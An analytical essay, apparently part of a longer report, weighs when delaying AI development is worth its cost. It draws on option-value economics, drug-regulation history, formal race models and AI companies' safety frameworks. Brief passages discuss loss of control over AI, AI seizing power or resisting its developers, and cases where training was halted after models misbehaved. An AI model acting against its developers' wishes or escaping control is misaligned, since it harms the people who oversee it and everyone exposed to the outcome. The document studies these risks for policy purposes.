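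## When does waiting cost more than acting?

A country may be right to give up a few months of its lead to avoid a mistake it could never undo. Whether it should wait depends on what it would learn by waiting and whether a rival would act in the meantime. Economists have studied such choices for decades, mostly in decisions about factories and patents.

### Two errors

Anyone who controls a new technology can go ahead with something harmful or hold back something useful. Drug regulators make both mistakes, and researchers have tried to measure the harm each one causes.

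The best-known harmful drug is thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957 and caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for more evidence and never approved it, and the drug harmed only about 17 children in the United States.

Congress tightened the rules for approving drugs in 1962, and Americans then often waited longer than Europeans for new ones. In the 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that beta-blockers, which European doctors already gave to heart patients, could save about 10,000 American lives a year. If he was right, each year of delay killed that many Americans, roughly the number of babies thalidomide harmed worldwide. American regulators were too slow to approve beta-blockers in general, but they were right to be wary of practolol, a European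 one that turned out to damage patients' eyes and that its maker withdrew from general use in the mid-1970s.

The harm from delaying a drug is harder to see than the harm from approving a bad one. Parents whose child was born with damaged limbs could find out that a drug had caused it and whom to blame. The family of a man who died of a heart attack in Ohio in 1975 had no way of knowing that a delayed drug might have saved him. Newspapers and politicians therefore punish a regulator much more for a bad approval than for a late one, which gives regulators a reason to be too slow.

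In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues later estimated that the faster decisions had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that turned out to be unsafe had caused the loss of at most 56,000. The FDA sped up largely by adding staff, so it did not have to accept weaker evidence. A government that paid for enough AI evaluators could shorten the delays that caution causes in the same way.

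Some of the harms from delaying AI are easy to see. A company that holds back a model can lose customers to a competitor within weeks, and politicians constantly talk about competition with China. The harm from a hasty release may come later and be hard to trace to one model. Critics of the FDA have good reason to think that regulators lean towards delay, but an AI company in a race doesn't face the same pressures. Other harms from delay are still hard to see, such as those to patients who would have benefited from a cure that arrives a year late.

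### What waiting buys

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) begins with a government that plans to build a canal through the Everglades, a wetland in Florida. The canal would permanently damage the wetland, but if the government postpones the canal, it can still build it later. It should therefore build only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin. By waiting, it keeps the chance to gain if the canal's prospects improve and avoids the loss if they get worse.

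McDonald and Siegel worked out how big the margin should be. If the benefits fluctuate but have no upward or downward trend, the owner of a project should go ahead once they reach ε/(ε − 1) times the cost, where

ε = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²).

Here r is the interest rate and σ² measures how much the benefits fluctuate from year to year. If both are 0.02, ε is 2 and the owner should wait until the benefits are twice the cost. A project that would only break even today is still worth 25 cents per dollar of cost, because the owner may get a better chance later. *The New Option View of Investment* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1995) is a simple introduction to this approach.

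Waiting has no such value if the owner can always get the money back, so the theory supports delay only for steps that are hard to reverse. Somebody also has to learn something during the delay. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, adds a small pilot as a third choice between deploying and waiting. A company that only waits keeps its options open but learns nothing about using AI in its own business. A pilot lets it learn while leaving the large, irreversible decision for later. Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners was a pilot in this sense. A pause during which nobody tests anything is much harder to justify.

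### When a rival may move first

A rival makes waiting less attractive. McDonald and Siegel consider an inventor whose invention would become worthless if somebody else launched a better product. They show that this risk has the same effect as a higher interest rate. If the risk is 10 per cent a year in the example above, adding it to the 2 per cent interest rate raises ε from 2 to 4, so the inventor should go ahead once the benefits are 1.33 times the cost.

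Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, modeled two firms each deciding when to adopt a new technology. If going first pays much better than going second, each firm wants to move just before the other. They adopt earlier and earlier, until the first firm ends up no better off than the second. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both can wait until a later date that is better for them.

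Waiting stops making sense when a rival is likely enough to move. Suppose a project will bring a gain of 100 with probability 0.6 and a loss of 80 with probability 0.4. Acting now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 80 = 28 on average. Waiting reveals whether the project is good but reduces the gain by a tenth. A country that waits goes ahead only if the project is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 90 = 54 on average, before accounting for a rival's move.

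Now suppose that a rival may act first, with probability p, and take the prize.

| If the rival acts first, the country that waited | Value of waiting | Waiting is better if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Gets nothing | 54(1 − p) | 48% |
| Loses 50 | 54(1 − p) − 50p | 25% |
| Gets nothing, but suffers the 80 if the project is bad | 54(1 − p) − 32p | 30% |
| Loses 50, and also suffers the 80 if the project is bad | 54(1 − p) − 82p | 19% |

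The first two rows cover harm that falls only on whoever acts. Even a country that would lose 50 by coming second should wait if the rival has less than a one-in-four chance of getting there during the delay. For a country seven months ahead, a two-month delay probably meets that condition, but a two-year delay probably doesn't. If the country learned nothing by waiting, however, waiting would be worth only 0.6 × 90 − 0.4 × 80 = 22, and acting now would be better even without a rival.

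### When the harm falls on everyone

A dangerous AI system could hurt people in every country, whichever country built it. The last two rows of the table allow for this, assuming that the rival acts without checking whether the project is bad. A country that waits can still be harmed by its rival's system, so the threshold falls from 48 to 30 per cent, or from 25 to 19. Acting now remains worth 28 to the country that acts, but if each of the two countries would suffer the loss of 80, it is worth 60 − 64 = −4 to them combined.

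One might expect a big enough catastrophe to make everybody careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it doesn't. In Tan's model, the winner takes everything. Let V be the prize, π the chance that the AI is safe, D the cost of a disaster to each player and I the cost of building the AI. The two players then get:

- Leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Follower: −(1 − π)D

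The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a player leads or follows, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. Leading is better whenever πV exceeds I, however large the loss from disaster, D, is. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which players go ahead despite expecting an overall loss. A larger D makes that region bigger.

This holds only if somebody will certainly deploy. In the worked example, raising the shared harm from 80 to 1,000 makes waiting the better choice for any p below about 87 per cent, because waiting might mean that nobody causes the disaster. The size of the harm stops mattering only when p reaches 100 per cent, so it can deter a government unless that government is sure its rival won't stop. Tan notes that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a more hopeful result by modelling the choice before a race begins, when both sides can still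 hold back.

Tan also shows how good intentions can make matters worse. Suppose a developer thinks its own system has a 40 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a rival's has a 50 per cent chance. If the disaster would mean a loss of 1,000, then by its own estimate the developer reduces the expected loss by 100 by going first. This added incentive grows with the size of the disaster. If both developers believe their own system is safer, at least one is wrong. Tan considers sharing the prize as one remedy. If the follower got half, nobody would gain by going first.

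### Growth against extinction

How much danger is worth accepting for the sake of the benefits? The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines that AI makes the economy grow by 10 per cent a year but brings a constant risk of human extinction, and asks how long to keep using it. His rule is to stop when

v(c) = g/δ.

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly chance of extinction and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of an average person's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is now about 6. If the risk is 1 per cent a year, g/δ is 10 and society should continue until v(c) reaches 10. If the risk is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5 and society should stop at once.

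The value of a year of life rises as people get richer. How fast it rises depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and when γ is 3, a quarter as much.

In Jones's second model, society takes the whole risk of extinction at once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the highest total risk worth taking in each case.

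| γ | Risk of 1% a year | One-off risk | One-off risk, if AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for the one-off risks) | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

With γ at 1, society would use AI for 40 years and become 55 times as rich if it survived. With γ at 2, it would stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer. When γ is 2, even infinite consumption would justify a one-off risk of only 7.1 per cent. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) similarly find that once γ is above 1, very little risk is worth taking, however fast AI makes the economy grow.

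Longer lives change the result because they don't lose value the way extra consumption does. They are therefore a much stronger reason to want AI quickly than extra consumption is. But the last column assumes that life expectancy doubles to 200 years, which is a lot to expect of any technology.

Jones says he made up the yearly risks of 1 and 2 per cent. He also leaves out safety research, and notes that it may be best to delay until such research has reduced the risk as far as it can. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include a pause of this kind and growth without AI, both of which weaken the case for taking large risks. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, finds that spending at least 1 per cent of national income a year on reducing the danger is justified in most of his scenarios, even if future generations count for nothing.

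In both of his models, Jones asks what a single decision-maker for the whole world should do, so stopping ends the danger. But if one country stops and another continues, the first gives up the growth and still faces much of the risk.

### How long to wait

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) makes the strongest recent case against a long delay. He counts only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. If the average person has 40 years left, and superintelligence would raise that to 1,400 by curing ageing, launching it at once increases life expectancy unless the chance that it kills everyone is above 97 per cent. If it would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

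That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then lets safety research reduce the danger over time and asks how long to wait. These are some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with the risk falling by the same percentage each year:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
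| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting is worthwhile as long as research reduces the danger faster than ordinary deaths accumulate. The longest waits come when research moves at a moderate pace, because very fast research is soon finished and very slow research isn't worth waiting for. In this model, people who care less about the distant future should wait longer, because centuries of extra life count for less.

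Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest just after a dangerous system exists, when they can study it directly. He therefore recommends moving quickly towards superintelligence, then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He thinks the most attractive pause is one in which the leading developer uses some of its lead to take precautions, since this pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But a lead of a few months leaves little time for precautions. He also warns that a pause could backfire by coming too early and discrediting later warnings, driving the work into secret military projects, or letting chips pile up so that progress is explosive when it resumes.

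The model probably overstates the harm of short delays. Bostrom assumes that 2.5 per cent of people die each year, which gives them an average of 40 more years. The actual rate is about 0.75 per cent, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people alive now will die decades from now. With the lower rate, the best wait in the middle of the table rises from 2.6 years to more than four.

A larger objection to Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, is that it leaves out everybody who might be born later. Bostrom argued in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays could be worthwhile for making extinction less likely. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the new paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent. Bostrom wrote in reply to a critic that he would not endorse the paper's narrow moral view all things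 considered, though it may be one part of a better one.

### Precaution and permission

Governments seldom have good numbers to put into such models, so they often rely on rules of thumb. The best known is the precautionary principle. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever introduces a technology to show that it is safe.

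The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that the strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything, because precautions have dangers too. A regulator who bans a drug until its maker proves it safe may kill patients who needed it. The hesitation argument illustrates the problem. When Bessent says there is no day after tomorrow if China wins, he is describing a possible, irreversible disaster and refusing to wait for proof. Unless the two dangers are compared, the precautionary principle supports his position as much as Amodei's.

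Opponents of the principle prefer permissionless innovation, a term the policy analyst Adam Thierer did much to popularise. It lets people try new things by default and deals with problems as they appear, through lawsuits, recalls and new laws. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomes Vance's Paris speech as a statement of this philosophy. This approach works well for most software, because users find faults that no tester would think of and the developer can fix them the following week.

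Permissionless innovation relies on people surviving their mistakes and correcting them, so it offers little protection against irreversible harm. A court can order compensation after a faulty product injures someone, but not after a catastrophe that destroys the courts themselves. Thierer accepts precaution for some catastrophic and irreversible dangers, so the two camps disagree about how likely such a danger must be to justify precaution and who has to prove it.

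The right amount of caution also varies between steps in AI development. A company can take down a chatbot on its own servers within minutes, but it can't recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Waiting is therefore much more valuable just before it publishes the weights. A pause is easy to end, but the lost months can't be recovered. Someone who thinks China could use those months to gain permanent dominance should treat the pause itself as irreversible, and then has to show that dominance is likely enough to justify the risks of hurrying.

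## What do formal models say about racing and safety?

Jones's calculations involve a single decision-maker, but two governments in a race must each guess what the other will do, since the other's choices affect how careful each can be without falling behind. In most models of such races, competition makes developers less careful. The models differ on whether a bigger lead, better information or stricter rules would help.

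### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

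A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if the other team's AI works, and 0 if anybody's AI causes a disaster. Here e is the team's enmity towards the other team. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that two teams know each other's ability and the leader is ahead by Δ. Once the leader has chosen its safety level, s, the follower has two options:

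- It can let the leader win. The leader's AI works with probability s, so the follower gets s(1 − e) on average.
- It can win by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Its own AI then works with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also what it gets on average.

A trailing team gains by cutting corners if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, the highest at which it still wins, or total safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

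| Lead (Δ) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | None |

In the second row, the follower gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by letting the leader win and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 by cutting corners, so it has no reason to cut them.

In this model, the leader's safety depends only on the ratio of lead to enmity, so until the leader reaches total safety, doubling the lead helps exactly as much as halving the enmity. Both people who want to widen the American lead with export controls and people who want better relations with China can cite this result. But a policy that widens the lead may also increase enmity. If chip controls raised the lead from 0.2 to 0.3 and enmity from 0.4 to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall from 0.5 to 0.375.

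In this model, a lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses it to take precautions. A government that widened its lead but kept going at full speed would get none of that safety benefit. Enmity also depends partly on what people believe about losing. Bessent's view of a Chinese victory implies an enmity close to 1, which leaves the least room for caution.

### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can take more risks when they know more. They draw each team's ability at random between zero and some maximum. A high maximum means that ability matters a lot compared with cutting corners. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

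| What each team knows | Enmity 1, maximum ability 2 | Enmity 0.5, maximum ability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 56% |
| Both teams' abilities | 42% | 42% |

A team that knows neither its own ability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. In these two examples, cutting corners would improve that chance too little to justify the extra danger. A team that knows only its own ability takes more risks the weaker it is, so the danger is greatest when both teams are weak. If both teams' abilities are public, two strong teams will also cut corners when they are close in ability.

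This result assumes that the team with the higher score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck. A number, m, measures how decisive a small lead is. With m at 6, a team whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 65 per cent of the time. As m rises without limit, the model's answer becomes Δ/e again. When luck matters more, cutting corners helps a team less, and the danger usually falls. In the paper's main example, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m is above about 6. In less decisive races, the benefit of discovering that one side is far ahead outweighs the harm of discovering that the two are close.

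They illustrate this with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942, American and British officials were much more confident that a bomb would work, and funding and secrecy increased. This fits the model, but America had also entered the war by then, which explains the secrecy at least as well.

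Two models from 2026 make a better case for openness. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that each decide when to permanently stop developing a dangerous technology. When the danger is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. If they find out too slowly, both may keep going until there is a disaster. Trust also matters, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably never stop has little reason to stop first. With moderate trust, finding out somewhat faster can do harm, because each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

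*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and restart AI development while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the best AI is ahead of that research. When the danger rises slowly, the firms race. When it rises quickly, they pace themselves without a government forcing them to. In between, either outcome is possible. Pacing becomes harder if firms can hide a new model for a while, because one firm can build a bigger lead before the other responds.

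The disagreement about openness is smaller than it looks because the two models have different assumptions. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose once and can't respond to each other, so learning that a rival is close can only tempt them to cut corners. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can see what a rival does and respond. It may therefore be safer for two countries to know whether the other has slowed down than to know exactly how good the other's best model is.

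### When the follower gambles

A wider lead is not always safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study rivals that learn about a technology over time and can deploy it before they know how to make it safe. A follower that is weak or only moderately hostile deploys the risky version only if it catches up. A capable and very hostile follower gambles on the risky version while it is behind because it has no other way to win, and the danger falls if it draws level. If China is that kind of follower, keeping it close behind could be more dangerous than letting it catch up.

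The only experiment among these studies offers some support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately but raised the player's risk of a setback, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. The researchers predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was 90 per cent than when it was 60, and that people's general attitude to risk would predict their choices, but neither prediction held. They then found that players who were behind, or whose opponent had just taken a risk, tended to take more risks. These patterns need to be tested again because the researchers looked for them after their original predictions had failed, and governments may behave differently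 from volunteers.

A leader can also use its lead to bargain with the follower. In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), Stafford and Trager describe a deal in which the follower gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a deal can be self-enforcing, because each side loses something by breaking it.

### When rules help

Rules that slow everybody down can help or hurt, depending on how dangerous haste is. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) model a short race for a huge prize. Teams that skip precautions work s times as fast but have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their winnings. The group is better off if every team skips precautions when s(1 − p), the speed gain multiplied by the chance of keeping the winnings, is more than 1. If careless teams are 1.5 times as fast, this holds up to a risk of 33 per cent.

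A careless team beats a careful one, and other teams copy the winners, so carelessness spreads whenever the risk of disaster is below 78 per cent. Rules help when the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent. Below that range they delay progress that is worth the risk, and above it teams are careful anyway. If skipping precautions made a team only 10 per cent faster, the range would be 9 to 70 per cent, so precautions that slow teams only slightly are worth requiring at much lower risks. These figures count only the effects on the teams. A disaster that also killed bystanders would justify rules at a far lower risk.

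Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, compares three laboratories racing each other with the same three under a common rule. Gan borrows a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering for AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a rule set the best pace for the three together, they would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6 per cent. If the rule could delay them by at most 12 months, the chance would be 47 per cent.

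The model helps explain why a laboratory might race even when it would gain from a common rule. By speeding up, each laboratory improves its own chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger. If one slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than under a common rule. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions, so the model can't be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is.

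Better safety research can lead laboratories to take more risks, an effect that Stafford, Trager and Dafoe also describe. In Gan's model, a 25 per cent increase in the yield of safety research would cut the risk from 75 to 63 per cent if the laboratories didn't change speed. They respond by speeding up, so the risk falls only to 66 per cent.

On Gan's figures, the risk also rises with the number of competitors, from 53 per cent with two laboratories to 81 per cent with four. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed. It also finds that if the market is big enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. But *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that competing firms may also wait too long,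 hoping to learn from a rival's mistakes.

In Gan's model, if every laboratory published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own work, so all would slow to the pace that is best for them jointly. But foreign competitors could read the findings too, so an American government that believed in the hesitation argument would have to give up much of its lead to get this benefit.

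### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether two governments could both hold back depends on what a country would gain by racing alone. In the prisoner's dilemma that the racing view assumes, it gains more than it would from joint restraint, and both countries end up racing (our payoff first, the rival's second):

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
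| We race | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

The other possibility is a stag hunt, named after two hunters who can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other helps, but is better off going after a hare if he expects the other to leave.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| We hold back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| We race | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A country that races alone now gets 2 instead of 12, and the other payoffs stay the same. If both countries hold back, neither wants to start racing, and if both race, neither wants to stop, so the governments' main problem is trusting each other to hold back.

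In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence would be a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. The second table uses their numbers but swaps the two payoffs where only one country races, to match their explanation.

They also argue that a country need not be certain that its rival is holding back. If the probability that the rival is holding back is p, then holding back is worth 10p on average, while racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better once p is above 11 per cent, so even fairly poor inspections might be enough. But this threshold depends on how bad it is to be left behind. If a country that held back alone got −50 instead of 0, it would need to be 86 per cent sure that its rival was holding back too. People who fear permanent domination by China have something like a −50 payoff in mind.

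### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman think racing alone would be worth little because winning would be so dangerous. For the sake of argument, they assume, as supporters of an American crash programme do, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. They then describe three dangers that follow from these assumptions.

The first risk is war, because a nuclear power about to lose its ability to retaliate would have a strong reason to attack its rival's data centres or chip factories while it still could. The second is losing control of the AI. The AI would bring a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for other countries to keep up, and Katzke and Futerman think control is hardest when abilities grow that fast. The third is that whoever controlled an AI able to defeat foreign armies could also overpower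 their own country's courts, legislature and voters, so winning the race might end democracy in the United States.

This is a good reply to anyone who expects an easy victory, but it doesn't show that a government would hold back. A president who expected to control the AI might not count concentrated power as a loss. Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government races. The government thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if it doesn't, which it considers as bad as losing control. They answer that both countries would prefer an agreement under which neither builds it.

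The danger of war also complicates the lesson of the race model. Katzke and Futerman accept that a rival is less likely to attack if it still thinks it can win the race. A wide lead could therefore give the leader time for precautions but also make an attack by its rivals more likely.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state that saw a rival close to dominance through AI would sabotage the project, first with spies and cyberattacks and, if necessary, by striking data centres. They think this threat could keep the peace, because each state would expect sabotage and none would risk rushing to build superintelligence. They call the result "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Fudenberg and Koh note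 that the AI Futures Project has also outlined how such threats might support cooperation between the United States and China.

If this is right, the hesitation argument is much weaker, because a country that fell behind could still stop the leader from turning a short lead into permanent dominance.

This kind of deterrence faces several objections. Nobody knows what a project on the verge of superintelligence would look like from outside, whereas a missile launch is hard to mistake. In Gan's version of the 18-month scenario, the second half of the gain in ability takes only about three months, which leaves spies little time. A government might attack an ordinary training run by mistake, or wait until it was too late.

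Sabotage may also achieve too little, because a cyberattack could ruin a few weeks of training while copies of the model survived elsewhere. Governments that feared attack would put their data centres underground or hide their progress, and hidden progress makes pacing harder in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Rendall and colleagues add that secrecy makes it harder to debate the dangers publicly.

Bombing a data centre in the United States would risk nuclear war, so American leaders might not believe a threat to do so. Katzke and Futerman reply that a desperate government might gamble on the war staying limited. But a more believable threat also makes it more likely that a false alarm starts a war.

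### How much safety slows development

All these arguments depend on how much time precautions cost. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, Δ measures the lead against the full cost of total safety. A lead of seven months, roughly the average American lead in recent years, therefore pays for very different amounts of caution:

| Delay that total safety would cause | Leader's safety if enmity is 1 | Leader's safety if enmity is 0.5 |
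|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 100% | 100% |
| 14 months | 50% | 100% |
| 35 months | 20% | 40% |
| 70 months | 10% | 20% |

The first few months of safety work probably reduce the danger more than the last few, so the lower rows may be too gloomy.

There are few measurements of how much safety work delays development, but they suggest that some kinds cause very little delay. In 2022 OpenAI reported that it had used people's ratings of GPT-3's answers to train the model to follow instructions, a technique that grew partly out of safety research. This took less than 2 per cent of the compute originally used to train GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger, so the alignment work also improved the product. But it taught the model to be helpful in conversation, which is much easier than controlling a system more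 capable than its developers.

Moving compute from capability research to safety research may also cause little delay. In Gan's model, raising safety research from 5 to 10 per cent of compute and cutting capability research from 50 to 45 per cent would add less than three weeks to the 18 months. Laboratories would learn about safety roughly a fifth faster. These figures depend on relationships that Gan assumed, so they only illustrate how small the delay could be.

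Testing a model before release delays it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent about seven months testing and improving it before releasing it in March 2023, but still kept a long lead over Chinese models. Some of that work also made GPT-4 more useful, and OpenAI could build other models in the meantime, so caution probably delayed the company by well under seven months.

The commercial cost may be larger if customers leave for less careful competitors, as *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns.

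The precaution that delays a team most is waiting for safety research that nobody has done yet. Amodei's extra year or two would be such a wait, and nobody knows whether it would be enough. If total safety took two years, a seven-month lead would be long enough for it only if enmity were below about 0.3.

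## What has competition done to companies' safety commitments?

Competition has made AI companies less willing to promise in advance that they will stop development, but it hasn't prevented them from stopping when their systems misbehaved. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing its models if they became dangerous before it had adequate safeguards. It dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that a company that stopped alone could make the world less safe. By October, OpenAI had halted training on its best models twice, and Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, was asking the whole industry to slow down.

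### How a conditional commitment works

In a conditional safety commitment, a company sets a danger threshold, decides how to test whether a model has reached it, and promises a response if it has. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) does this for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It covers only severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

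OpenAI rates a model "High" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can carry out an attack from start to finish on reasonably well-defended targets. It rates a model "Critical" if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI runs automated tests before release and can ask experts to investigate further. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then recommends what to do, but senior management can reject its advice. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and must halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

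A company can weaken any of the three parts. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, dropping the requirement to protect them against theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic said the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past the safeguards. That may be correct, but when a company changes a rule days before first applying it, outsiders can't easily tell whether evidence or a launch date prompted the change.

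### How competitors entered the texts

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to lower its own requirements in an area where another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that the release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer". Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it appeared.

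The last condition stops two companies from endlessly undercutting each other, because neither may have weaker safeguards than the other. But one careless company could still lead OpenAI to lower its safeguards to just above that company's level.

Competitors affect Google DeepMind's decisions in similar ways under its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), though the framework has no separate clause about them. The company says that some precautions would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". When deciding whether to release a model that people could misuse, it may consider whether other public models are equally capable and poorly protected. If they are, it says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". It can also accept its protection against theft as adequate if it matches that of similar models.

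Google DeepMind doesn't promise to announce such a judgement or to stay safer than the careless company. The frontierrisk newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* argues that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

The reasoning about marginal risk is fairly good for misuse, because a terrorist who can already get help from one unprotected model gains little from another. But if five companies reason this way, there are five unprotected models, and fixing the original one no longer helps.

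The reasoning fails for models that act against their developers' wishes, because a second uncontrolled system adds to the danger whatever the first one does. Google DeepMind seems to recognise this, since it lists the protections on other public models as a consideration for misuse but not for the dangers of AI that automates AI research. OpenAI's clause covers all its categories, including self-improvement, but its condition about overall risk should rule out most such cases.

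### Anthropic gives up stopping alone

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says that Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic's February 2026 *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced this commitment with two lists. One covers what Anthropic expects to do regardless of what its competitors do, and the other covers what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

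The lists differ most for the most capable systems. Anthropic sets a threshold at AI that could fit two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. At that point, it thinks every developer should be able to show that even a powerful state or the developer's own chief executive could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, logs of all critical development work, and regular tests of its models' behaviour, but it does not guarantee that these will make the models safe enough.

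Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what all developers do. If careful companies paused, it says, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research on leading models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

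Anthropic will still delay a model in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good |
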